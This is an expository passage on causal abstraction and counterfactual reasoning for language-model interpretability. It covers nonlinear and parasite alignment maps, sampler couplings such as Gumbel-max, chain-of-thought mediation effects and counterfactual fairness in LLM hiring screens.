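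The second concerns the output. One neuron in the second hidden layer, P, is 1 when the two inputs are equal. Another, Q, is 1 unless both inputs are 1. Under one labelling the output is "not P", and under another it is "Q and not P". These disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which is impossible because the inputs would have to be different and also both be 1. The recorded activations therefore fit both labellings.

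However, an experimenter can force that state by inserting P's activation from the input (0, 1) and Q's activation from the input (1, 1), which makes both neurons 0. The first labelling predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0, so the result will contradict at least one of them. The question was unanswerable only from the evidence used in the search.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would leave only one, and ask whether a researcher should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving a part out. A later section discusses whether an explanation needs to be unique.

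### Maps powerful enough to fit any algorithm

A network may store a variable in a direction that involves many neurons, so the groups in an alignment need not consist of whole neurons. Methods such as DAS use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to turn a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates between two runs, applies the map in reverse, and lets the network continue.

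DAS uses rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and a network could store information in a curved or otherwise nonlinear form. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. The theorem covers interventions that insert values arising from some input or from earlier interventions of the same kind. It has five assumptions:

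1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

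The proof puts the algorithm into the map. Since each input leaves distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and store in one coordinate the value that the algorithm's variable would have. When the researcher swaps that coordinate, the reverse map can convert each resulting combination into activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The experiment then succeeds every time, even if the network never computed the variable.

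The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found such maps by training them. One task was indirect object identification, with an algorithm that first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

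In practice, the learned map had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences. Another task was to decide whether two pairs of items both contained equal items or both contained unequal items. There, the nonlinear maps fitted two algorithms well but stayed near 50% accuracy for a third. The researchers attribute this to a map that was too small, since the layer still seemed to contain the necessary information.

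One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate as the model's performance improved, as one would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They recommend linear maps when a researcher has reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise a compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

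Researchers disagree about whether features are linear. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store the sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, but when the paper was written, nobody knew of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

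The question "Does this network implement this algorithm?" is therefore underspecified until someone states which maps and interventions are allowed. It then has a definite answer, although a search may miss a suitable map that exists.

### Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason

Restricting the maps makes the question answerable, but the answer may still not be what the researcher wanted to know. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can match a network to an algorithm the network does not use.

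For example, suppose a layer holds two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. The second, n, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the network writes a plural verb when n is positive. We can also describe this layer with the coordinates g and w = n − g.

For "the man", g and n are both −1, so w is 0. A researcher inserts g = 1 from "the woman" and leaves w at 0. Converting back gives n = w + g = 1, and the network writes a plural verb. The subject's gender seems to control the verb's number, but only because changing g while holding w fixed also changes n.

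This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the network uses n whenever it writes a verb. The patched activations, g = 1 and n = 1, are the ordinary activations for "the women", so checking whether a patch stays close to natural activations would not reveal the problem.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs into two classes and another that controls the output, provided that the classes are compact and far enough apart. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

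They then looked for such cases in real models. In Pythia-1B, a linear map made a subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. This does little harm because nobody would propose it as an explanation. The second case is more troubling because the algorithm is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and a public benchmark had proposed that it uses a carry variable. They could not find one using rotations, but they did using a slightly more flexible linear map, and intervening through that map changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts.

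Two further tests suggest that the model does not use this supposed carry. The researchers moved the activations to many points in the plane that the map had found and recorded the answers. One direction in the plane separated problems with a carry from those without, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For a feature that the model does seem to use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the two directions could coincide. The researchers also removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. They note that self-repair could hide a larger effect, so this second test alone is not conclusive.

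### Setting a concept to a value

The effect of increasing a concept, such as honesty, may depend on how a researcher increases it. Total cholesterol presents the same problem in medicine. It combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which we can suppose protects against it. A diet could raise total cholesterol by 20 units by raising LDL, which would increase the risk of heart disease, or by raising HDL, which would reduce it. Two correctly run trials could therefore produce opposite results for "the effect of total cholesterol".

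In a network, many activation vectors usually correspond to the same value of a concept. Take a layer with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, that are both 0. A researcher measures the concept as c = h₁ + h₂, and the later layers compute 2h₁ − h₂. There are many ways to set c to 1:

| New activations | Output |
|---|---|
| h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 | 2 |
| h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 | −1 |
| h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations gives the result in the last row, which is the smallest change. Copying the activations from a prompt where c is 1 could give any of the three results. Each output is exact, but "the effect of setting the concept to 1" is underspecified until the researcher chooses a rule, such as making the smallest change or averaging over real prompts.

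No rule is necessary if all activations with the same value of c have the same effect on everything downstream. An exact causal abstraction has this property for every intervention it covers, so researchers can test for one by setting a concept to the same value in several ways and checking whether the results agree. If the results differ, the concept combines things that have different effects in the network, and splitting it may help, just as doctors measure LDL and HDL cholesterol separately.

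A concept can also be too narrow. Geiger and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Setting the colour to crimson is unambiguous, but the explanation implies that the shade of red matters to the bird, when it does not.

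### What learned features can identify

Researchers can try to learn concepts from data instead of choosing them in advance, but many coordinate systems describe the same activations exactly. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden layer's coordinates are rotated by 20 degrees, so each input affects both neurons in that layer. After the coordinates are rotated back, each input affects only one coordinate. The rotation loses no information, so both descriptions support the same predictions.

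Statistics alone may give no reason to prefer either system. If two concepts are independent and follow the same bell curve, turning the axes by any angle gives two new variables that are also independent and follow that bell curve. A method that has only the combined data cannot identify the original pair. As Joshi and colleagues point out, earlier theorems prove more generally that hidden variables cannot be recovered without labels unless the data or the model has additional structure.

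Causal representation learning studies which additional structure is enough to identify the underlying variables. It usually assumes that these variables produced the observations through an unknown but reversible function, so that the observations determine the variables. Most results also require data gathered while different variables were being changed. The best guarantee is normally identification up to order and scale, meaning that the method finds the correct variables but not their names, order or units. A learned feature might then be sentiment, but the method would not establish which value counts as neutral or what it means for a text to be twice as positive.

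Joshi and colleagues discuss one method of this type, the sparse shift autoencoder. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, without information about which ones or how many. Under the method's assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary between the texts, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has no such guarantee, since a different set of features might reconstruct the activations equally well. Researchers often check the features by testing whether a written description of each one predicts when it is active, but Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that even features from random structure can score highly on this test.

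Even a correctly identified feature, such as the subject's gender in the example with g and n, may have no effect on the output, so researchers still need interventions and a rule for carrying them out.

Researchers studying a language model can write prompts that separate concepts which usually occur together. If positive reviews in the data are mostly about films and negative ones mostly about restaurants, they can add negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews so that sentiment and topic vary separately. This does not work for concepts that go together by definition. A whole number is even exactly when the next one is odd, so no collection of prompts can show whether a feature represents "this number is even" or "the next number is odd".

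## What a model would have written: counterfactuals about sampled text

Given the same text, a language model's network produces the same scores for the next token every time, apart from rounding. The output still varies between runs because the software converts the scores into probabilities and a separate program, the sampler, draws one token at random. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the output ends. When the temperature setting is zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, so running a different prompt shows what the model would have written in response to it.

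Suppose a model using ordinary sampling wrote the token A. Would it still have written A under a different prompt, or if someone had edited its activations? Full intervention access provides the exact probabilities of each token before and after the change. But the question is about a pair of random draws, one that happened and one that didn't, and those probabilities don't determine how the two draws are related. Answering it also requires a coupling, which is a joint distribution over both draws.

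### Four answers about one token

A model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An edit to the network changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the model wrote A before the edit, how likely is it that it would have written A after the edit?

A simple sampler draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. It divides this range into one interval per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains u. If the intervals come in the order A, B, C, then A covers 0 to 0.5 both before and after the edit. Every u that produced A still produces it, so the probability that a model that wrote A would still have written it after the edit is 1.0.

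If the order is B, A, C, then A covers 0.3 to 0.8 before the edit and 0.2 to 0.7 after it. Since the model wrote A, u was between 0.3 and 0.8. After the edit, the model still writes A if u was below 0.7 and writes C otherwise, so the probability that it still writes A is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

A researcher who reruns the edited model with fresh random numbers gets A half the time, so this method gives a probability of 0.5. A fourth method, Gumbel-max, gives about 0.91.

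Other couplings give any answer from 0 to 1. To get 0, the sampler can use the order A, B, C before the edit and B, C, A after it. A then covers 0 to 0.5 before and 0.5 to 1 after, so no value of u produces A both times.

All these samplers produce each token with the correct probability, both before and after the edit, so experiments that do not record or repeat the sampler's draws can't distinguish them. The two-model proof applies here, with the sampler's random number as the hidden disturbance.

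The output does not reveal the value of u. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* proves that counterfactuals are identifiable in some models where, when a variable's parents are fixed, each outcome comes from exactly one noise value. A sampler does not meet this condition, because half of all possible values of u produce the same token A.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max method

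The order of the intervals is arbitrary, and some orders have odd consequences. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the second outcome happened and the intervals are in numerical order, the third would have happened after the change, even though the change made it less likely and left the second as likely as before. If the last two intervals are swapped, the fourth would have happened instead.

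To rule out the first of these results, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p be an outcome's probability before the change and p′ its probability after it. If outcome i happened, the counterfactual outcome cannot be j whenever

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

In other words, the outcome can switch to j only if j's probability grew by a larger factor than i's.

In the three-token example, the factors are 1 for A, 2/3 for B and 1.5 for C, so A may switch to C but not to B. C never switches, because its factor is the largest. So 0.2 of C's 0.3 probability after the edit comes from runs that produced C before, which leaves at most 0.1 for runs that switch from A. A run that produced A therefore has a chance of between 0.8 and 1.0 of producing it again. Both interval samplers satisfy the condition, but fresh noise doesn't, since it turns A into B a fifth of the time.

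Stability therefore narrows the range of answers but doesn't determine a single one. Oberst and Sontag get a single answer from the Gumbel-max method, which gives every token its own noise. For each token, the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes g = −log(−log u), which follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds g to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then picked with exactly the probability the model gave it.

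Suppose the noise is 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B and 1.5 for C:

| Token | Noise | Total before the edit | Total after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.69 + 0.9 = 0.21 | −0.69 + 0.9 = 0.21 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.20 + 0.2 = −1.00 | −1.61 + 0.2 = −1.41 |
| C | 1.5 | −1.61 + 1.5 = −0.11 | −1.20 + 1.5 = 0.30 |

The model wrote A but would have written C after the edit. The method satisfies stability because it keeps the noise fixed, so another token can overtake A only if its log-probability rises relative to A's.

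With other noise, A would have stayed ahead. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive how often the same token wins both times. For A, the probability is

1 / (1 + max(0.3/0.5, 0.2/0.5) + max(0.2/0.5, 0.3/0.5)) = 1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) ≈ 0.455

A has to beat each rival in both draws, so the formula uses the draw in which that rival is stronger relative to A. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of A in the first draw, gives 0.91.

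If nobody saved the noise, a researcher can draw values that are consistent with the token the model wrote:

1. Draw a total for A from the standard Gumbel distribution, which the winning total follows whichever token wins.
2. Draw a total for each other token from its own Gumbel distribution, shifted by its log-probability, and allow only values below A's total.
3. Subtract the old log-probabilities to get the noise.
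4. Add the new log-probabilities and pick the highest total.

Repeated many times, this gives A 91% of the time and C 9% of the time. It does not recover the noise of the actual run, because the output shows only which token had the highest total.

### Other samplers and bounds

Gumbel-max is one of many samplers that satisfy stability, and it doesn't keep as many outcomes unchanged as possible. In the three-token example, the token stays the same after the edit in 85% of runs with Gumbel-max and 90% with the intervals in the order A, B, C. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single sampler can keep the most outcomes unchanged for every pair of probability lists. They suggest choosing a sampler to suit its purpose, such as estimating an average effect with the least random error, and they train samplers to do this.

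Stability is also open to dispute. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) describes a treatment that, according to experts, never makes any individual worse, but stability can still allow a bad counterfactual outcome for a treated patient. The paper proposes adding such expert knowledge as a constraint and reporting the range of answers over all the remaining models.

Ranges avoid an arbitrary choice, but they can be too wide to be useful. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies processes in which each action leads at random to a new state. It notes that loose bounds on single steps compound quickly over several steps. If the three-token example repeated at 20 positions with independent noise, then under stability the chance that all 20 tokens stay A would lie between about 1% (0.8²⁰) and 100%.

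The same paper adds a second assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, which says that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and that outcomes that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely. According to *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), the bounds without these two assumptions tend to be loose or to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Data on separate draws cannot confirm either assumption, just as they cannot confirm cross-world independence.

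### Replaying sentences through an edited model

Researchers who edit one fact in a model usually want to know what else changed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, asked how the edited model would have written sentences that the original model had already written. They inferred Gumbel noise for each token of a sentence and replayed it through the edited model. They tested three kinds of intervention on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b:

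- **Fact editing.** A method called MEMIT changes some MLP weights. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- **Steering.** This shifts activations while the model runs, either to make it more truthful or to make its representations of men's biographies resemble those of women's.
- **Instruction tuning.** This is further training on examples of following instructions.

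Each original model continued 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences. Few of the openings were related to the intervention, so a precise intervention should have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original continuation into its counterfactual, relative to length. Fact editing was the most precise intervention, but it still changed the text by 10–15%. In one continuation, instruction tuning changed an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player.

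They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model placed it in Rome in 54.6% of them and kept it in Paris in 45.4%. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding year from 1308 to 1108.

These results are good evidence that the edits have side effects. If an edit had left all the probabilities unchanged, replaying the noise would have reproduced the original sentences exactly. The size of the side effects is less certain because it depends partly on the coupling. When Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, changed single words in a model's output and regenerated the rest, interval sampling altered more of the later text than Gumbel-max did. The 10–15% figure therefore reflects both the edit and the Gumbel-max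 method.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel-max is not the only possible choice. Other samplers produce the same probabilities but may give substantially different counterfactuals, and some of these also satisfy stability. The researchers defend Gumbel-max with what they describe as an appeal to precedent, citing a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise, and the option with the highest total wins. If there are more than two options and the noise has the same distribution for each, only Gumbel noise produces the probabilities that language models use. Gumbel-max is therefore unique among samplers of Thurstone's type, but nothing in a network's weights requires a sampler of that type.

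Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step, so they can replay the noise instead of inferring it. In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure on an island and loses everything she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used fresh noise. When they reused the saved noise, Maeve still sailed the seven seas to the same island, but she was reunited with a lost love there.

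Changing the name changed the ending in this run with this sampler, but another sampler might have preserved the ending or changed it sooner. This example cannot establish that the model tends to write happier endings for captains called Maeve. Testing that would require sampling many stories with each name, and using fresh noise for each story would be enough.

Later projects use the method mainly to keep texts similar. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, to show users what would have happened if they had worded their request differently. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) infers noise for a piece of student writing and replays it with a different target score in the prompt. If a student wrote the original, no sampler produced it, so there is no true noise to recover. The method can still produce a useful variation on the text, but its output is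 not what the student would have written.

The method can also preserve the wrong kind of similarity. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared, as it raises A from 0.5 to 0.91 here. If A is the letter of a multiple-choice answer and the new prompt lists the options in a different order, the method favours a different answer because it favours the same letter.

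### Rerunning the model with fresh noise

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that, in general, you can find out what a model might have written under another prompt by simply running that prompt. In the three-token example, this gives 0.5. The method works for any model you can query, including commercial ones whose samplers are secret.

On this argument, drawing a token is a basic random event with no hidden noise behind it. The actual output then shows only how the model responded to the actual prompt. Because each token depends on all the text before it, a different prompt changes the conditions of every draw, and the old output gives no information about what the new one would have been.

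Beckers treats stability as an optional bias that is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. Someone looking for an explanation may want a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different output, and a method that favours similar outputs makes such changes harder to find. Beckers also objects that Gumbel-max adds preferences that stability does not require. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the second happens, and an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows the two remaining outcomes to keep their new probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but Gumbel-max gives 0.35 and 0.65.

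The simple rule also has a difficulty, because its answer depends on which variables the graph includes. Suppose a new prompt differs only by an extra space and leaves all the probabilities for the next token unchanged. In Beckers's graph, the prompt is a direct cause of the token, so we can infer nothing from the old draw, and A has a chance of 0.5. Chatzi and colleagues include the list of probabilities as a variable between the text and the token. One of Beckers's own rules is that a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs, so in their graph the token is certain to be A.

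Beckers also shows how to impose stability without specifying a sampler, by excluding the forbidden tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the three-token example, this removes B and gives A a chance of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. No sampler that satisfies stability can give this answer, since all of them give at least 0.8. Averaged over all the tokens the model might originally have written, the rescaled answers also produce C 48% of the time, while the edited model writes it 30% of the time. This mismatch may be acceptable to someone who wants only plausible alternatives, but not to someone who wants to divide a measured change among individual cases.

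### What a logged seed settles

One might reply that real samplers run on deterministic computers, and a company can keep the code and log every random number. If its sampler uses the order B, A, C and the logged value of u is 0.75, the model would have written C after the edit. The company can check this by rerunning the unit.

This shows what that program would have produced on that occasion. But another company might run the same network with the intervals in the order A, B, C. The two products would have the same probabilities for every prompt and every edit, yet in the second one A would always have stayed A. The order may depend only on how someone numbered the vocabulary, so the difference isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

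Beckers makes a similar point about a sampler that takes its seed from the exact time it runs. If it ran on a Tuesday, the questions "What would the model have written under the other prompt?" and "What would it have written under the other prompt if it had been Wednesday?" can have entirely different answers, even though the day of the week is irrelevant to both prompts.

A log also requires a rule for matching old draws to new tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the seed isn't enough when they feed part of the old output back to the model, because the generator would restart from its first number partway through the text. They instead resume with the draw that originally followed the edited word. But if the new text later takes one more token to express the same idea, every draw after that is paired with a different word than before.

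The question about the program is unidentified if the logs are lost, while the question about the network alone is underspecified because it leaves the choice of sampler open.

### Averages and individual cases

Many questions about sampled text are about averages, so they don't need a coupling. If a prompt raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 70%, the average effect is 30 percentage points however the draws are paired. The coupling matters for how many individual answers changed, and which ones.

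Oberst and Sontag used this division to check a computer-generated policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients and derived the new policy from their records. Standard methods rated it better than the policy that had treated the patients, although it was worse. Oberst and Sontag then used Gumbel-max to estimate how each patient would have fared under the new policy. This gave the same overly optimistic average, as they prove it must, but it also identified the patients, 10% of the total, who had died but supposedly would have lived. One of these patients' records revealed that the new policy would have mistakenly stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the model did not include blood sugar. Another coupling might have flagged different patients. This does little harm when experts use the list only to decide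 which records to examine, but it would matter in a lawsuit over one death.

Comparisons between models can also depend on the coupling. Suppose two models have identical probabilities and each answers a question correctly half the time. With separate noise, one beats the other in half of all comparisons, but with shared noise they always tie. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that shared noise can reduce the number of samples needed to compare average scores reliably, and that it can change rankings based on which of two models gives the better answer. The coupling changes what these rankings measure, but not what average scores measure.

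### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The prompt then affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning, which makes the sampled text a mediator, like aspirin in the drug example. To estimate the average outcome under prompt a with the reasoning the model would have produced under a′, a researcher can

1. sample reasoning under a′,
2. paste it after prompt a,
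3. sample an answer, and
4. repeat with fresh noise and average.

This is the mediation formula. It requires cross-world independence, which holds here because the sampler uses separate noise for the reasoning and the answer. The average direct and indirect effects can therefore be calculated without specifying a coupling between the two prompts.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates such effects for hints that point a model towards a particular answer. With one type of hint, the indirect effect through the reasoning was clearly different from zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two sets of questions and for Qwen-3-32B on one of them. In several cases it was larger than the direct effect. With a hint in the question's metadata, the direct effect usually dominated, and Qwen's reasoning worked against the hint. However, pasted reasoning may not fit its new prompt,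 for example if it discusses a hint that is no longer there.

Other studies measure the importance of single sentences. *Thought Anchors* (2025) repeatedly regenerates a model's reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards and uses the versions in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. It then compares how often the model reaches each answer with and without the original sentence. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, such as a decision to backtrack, mattered more than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

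A sentence can seem unimportant because the model writes the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many times a researcher must remove an idea before it stops coming back, and measures the effect of keeping it out of the entire text. The two measures correspond to different interventions, so they can disagree without either being wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that consequential steps are relatively rare and that a language model acting as judge cannot reliably identify them from the text alone.

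*Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* call their measures "counterfactual", but they compare distributions of answers, which requires only fresh samples. Determining whether a sentence made the difference in one particular run requires a coupling. Suppose the answer is correct in 70% of continuations with the sentence and 40% without it. If the answer was correct in this run, the chance that it would have been wrong without the sentence is 60% with fresh noise. Across all possible couplings, that chance ranges from 43% (0.3/0.7) to 86% (0.6/0.7).

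*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines the probability that a reasoning step is both necessary and sufficient for a correct answer. If this means that the same run would be right with the step and wrong without it, the probability in this example is between 30% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires a coupling or another assumption.

Even an average effect needs a coupling when a sampled sentence is a recanting witness. Suppose a prompt Z affects an early claim R, a later sentence V repeats R, and the final answer Y depends on both. The numbers can be those from the proof by Avin and colleagues: R is 1 with probability 2/3 when Z is 0 and 1/3 when Z is 1, and Y is 1 if R, V or a fair coin is 1. To isolate the path Z → R → V → Y, a researcher gives V the claim written under Z = 1 and gives the answer step the claim written under Z = 0. This is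 easy to do by editing the text, but the effect depends on how the two versions of R go together:

| How the sampler pairs the two versions of R | Chance that both are 0 | Chance that Y is 1 | Average path effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first model of the proof | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Gumbel-max, which matches the second model | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 2/9 | 8/9 | 1/18 |

The last column subtracts 5/6, the chance that Y is 1 given only that Z is 0. All three rows come from the same network with the same probabilities. A researcher who samples both versions of R afresh has chosen the last row.

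## Questions that depend on the world outside the network

Some questions about language models depend on what would have happened outside the network. Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects a woman, and she asks whether it would have rejected her had she been a man. Her CV reflects years of education, work and family life, and her gender may have influenced any of them. The company using the model can log every random number its sampler draws, but it has no record of how her life would have gone if she had been born a man.

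### Changing the name and changing the person

The simplest test is to put a man's name on the CV and run the model again. This is an intervention on the input, so the answer is exact, and even a customer who can only send prompts can get it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compares a model's scores for the same CV under twelve male and twelve female Japanese names.

Researchers who swap names must still choose which cues to change. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and treats the race and gender labels as shorthand for signals in the names, not as anyone's true demographics. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) also varies pronouns, an opening adjective, and phrases about leadership and colleagues. Changing all these cues may have a larger effect than changing the name alone, and the two results would not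 contradict each other.

Some legal tests are close to a name swap. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) quotes a 1996 US court opinion that the central question in employment discrimination cases is whether the employer would have taken the same action if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser take "everything else" to mean the applicant's job-related characteristics under her actual gender.

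In the earlier notation, this question is about Y(a, M(a′)), where a is "man", a′ is "woman" and M is qualifications. This is a cross-world counterfactual, but the applicant's M(a′) is written on her CV, and the company can run the model on that CV with a man's name. If the name is the only other sign of her gender, this gives the answer for each applicant.

But the applicant may have meant to ask what would have happened if she had lived as a man. She might then have studied another subject or never taken time off to care for children, and her CV would have been different. Working out how it would have differed requires a causal model of the world. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates fairness measures with tables of imaginary job applicants, which include the education and hobby each applicant would have had under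 the other gender. No real dataset can contain this information.

"Had she been a man" is therefore underspecified until someone chooses whether it means changing the name or changing the person. If it means changing the person, the question is usually also unidentified.

### A career break as a recanting witness

A small example shows what access to the network can and cannot settle. Suppose that 40% of women and 20% of men in a profession have had a career break, and that the rate would be 40% if everyone were a woman and 20% if everyone were a man. People who have had a break fail a skills test, and everyone else passes. The screening model receives the test result and the employment dates. It ignores names and invites only applicants who passed the test and had no break.

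The employer may use the test, but may not penalise the break itself, because breaks are a proxy for gender. Gender thus affects the decision by two routes:

- **permitted:** gender → break → test → decision
- **forbidden:** gender → break → decision

The model invites 60% of women and 80% of men. It rejects a woman with a career break under any name, so changing her name has no effect. Whether the model would have invited her if she had been a man depends on whether she would still have had the break.

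To isolate the forbidden route, we start with everyone as a man. We then give the decision the break each person would have had as a woman, but keep the test result they would have had as a man. The career break must take both values at once, so it is a recanting witness. The answers depend on how the two possible careers of each person go together:

| Who would have a break | Chance that a woman rejected for a break would have been invited as a man | Effect of the forbidden route on the invitation rate |
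|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a break as a man would also have one as a woman | 50% | −20 points |
| The two are unrelated | 80% | −32 points |
| Nobody would have a break both as a man and as a woman | 100% | −40 points |

The last row might be roughly right if women took breaks to raise children, men took them for military service, and different people were involved. All three rows are compatible with the same rates of career breaks.

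The network is also the same in every row. A researcher can run it on all four combinations of break and test result and learn its entire decision rule. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models a population judged by an algorithm by taking the original causal model and replacing only the function that made the decision. Access to the network reveals this replacement function, but not the function that determines who takes a career break or that function's hidden inputs, which are part of the world outside the network.

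*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) applies the recanting-witness theorem to the effects of sensitive attributes such as gender. In the toy network, the researcher could run the witness on both inputs, but no one can rerun a person's career with a different gender.

The separable treatments proposed by Robins and colleagues do not help either, because both routes start with the career, so dividing gender cannot separate them.

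Access to the network does settle some useful questions. When the researcher submits a CV with a break and a passed test, the model rejects it, which proves that the model penalises breaks. If the company changes the model to use only the test result, the forbidden route has no effect in any row of the table, so the company can remove the route without knowing how much harm it did. Removing it is harder with real CVs, because a model could infer a break from many parts of the text.

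### Fairness research without the missing facts

Much research on causal fairness deals with this lack of information. Counterfactual fairness, a well-known standard, requires that each person get the same outcome they would have gotten if their sensitive attribute were different. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that the measures behind this standard can never be computed from observational data and a causal graph alone, even without hidden common causes. The standard's original proponents assumed that the full causal model was available.

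Researchers can sometimes put bounds on an effect they cannot identify, though the bounds may be narrow or very wide. Wu and colleagues find the smallest and largest effects possible among all the causal models that fit the data. They tested this on artificial data where they knew the true effects. In one test with a hidden common cause, the true effect for a group of similar individuals was 0.15, but the bounds ran from −0.45 to 0.55, so the data did not establish the direction of the discrimination. In another test without hidden common causes, the true average effect was 0.179 and the bounds were 0.177 and 0.184.

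Nabi and Shpitser suggest two other options. Researchers can try to measure the hidden variables or good proxies for them, or they can limit the effect of a larger, identifiable set of paths that includes the forbidden ones. The second option is safe only if the larger effect is at least as big as the forbidden one, as when all the paths have effects in the same direction. In the hiring example, both paths together lower the invitation rate by 20 points, but the forbidden path alone may lower it by 40, because some people would have a break only if they were men.

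One method deletes arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes identifiable. Critics call this "redefining success". A decision that is fair in the altered model may still be unfair in the world.

Statistics also cannot determine which routes are forbidden. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. The effect of gender through such a test could therefore be discriminatory in one job and acceptable in another, even if it were the same size in both. The amount of discrimination is underspecified until someone decides which routes count as discriminatory.

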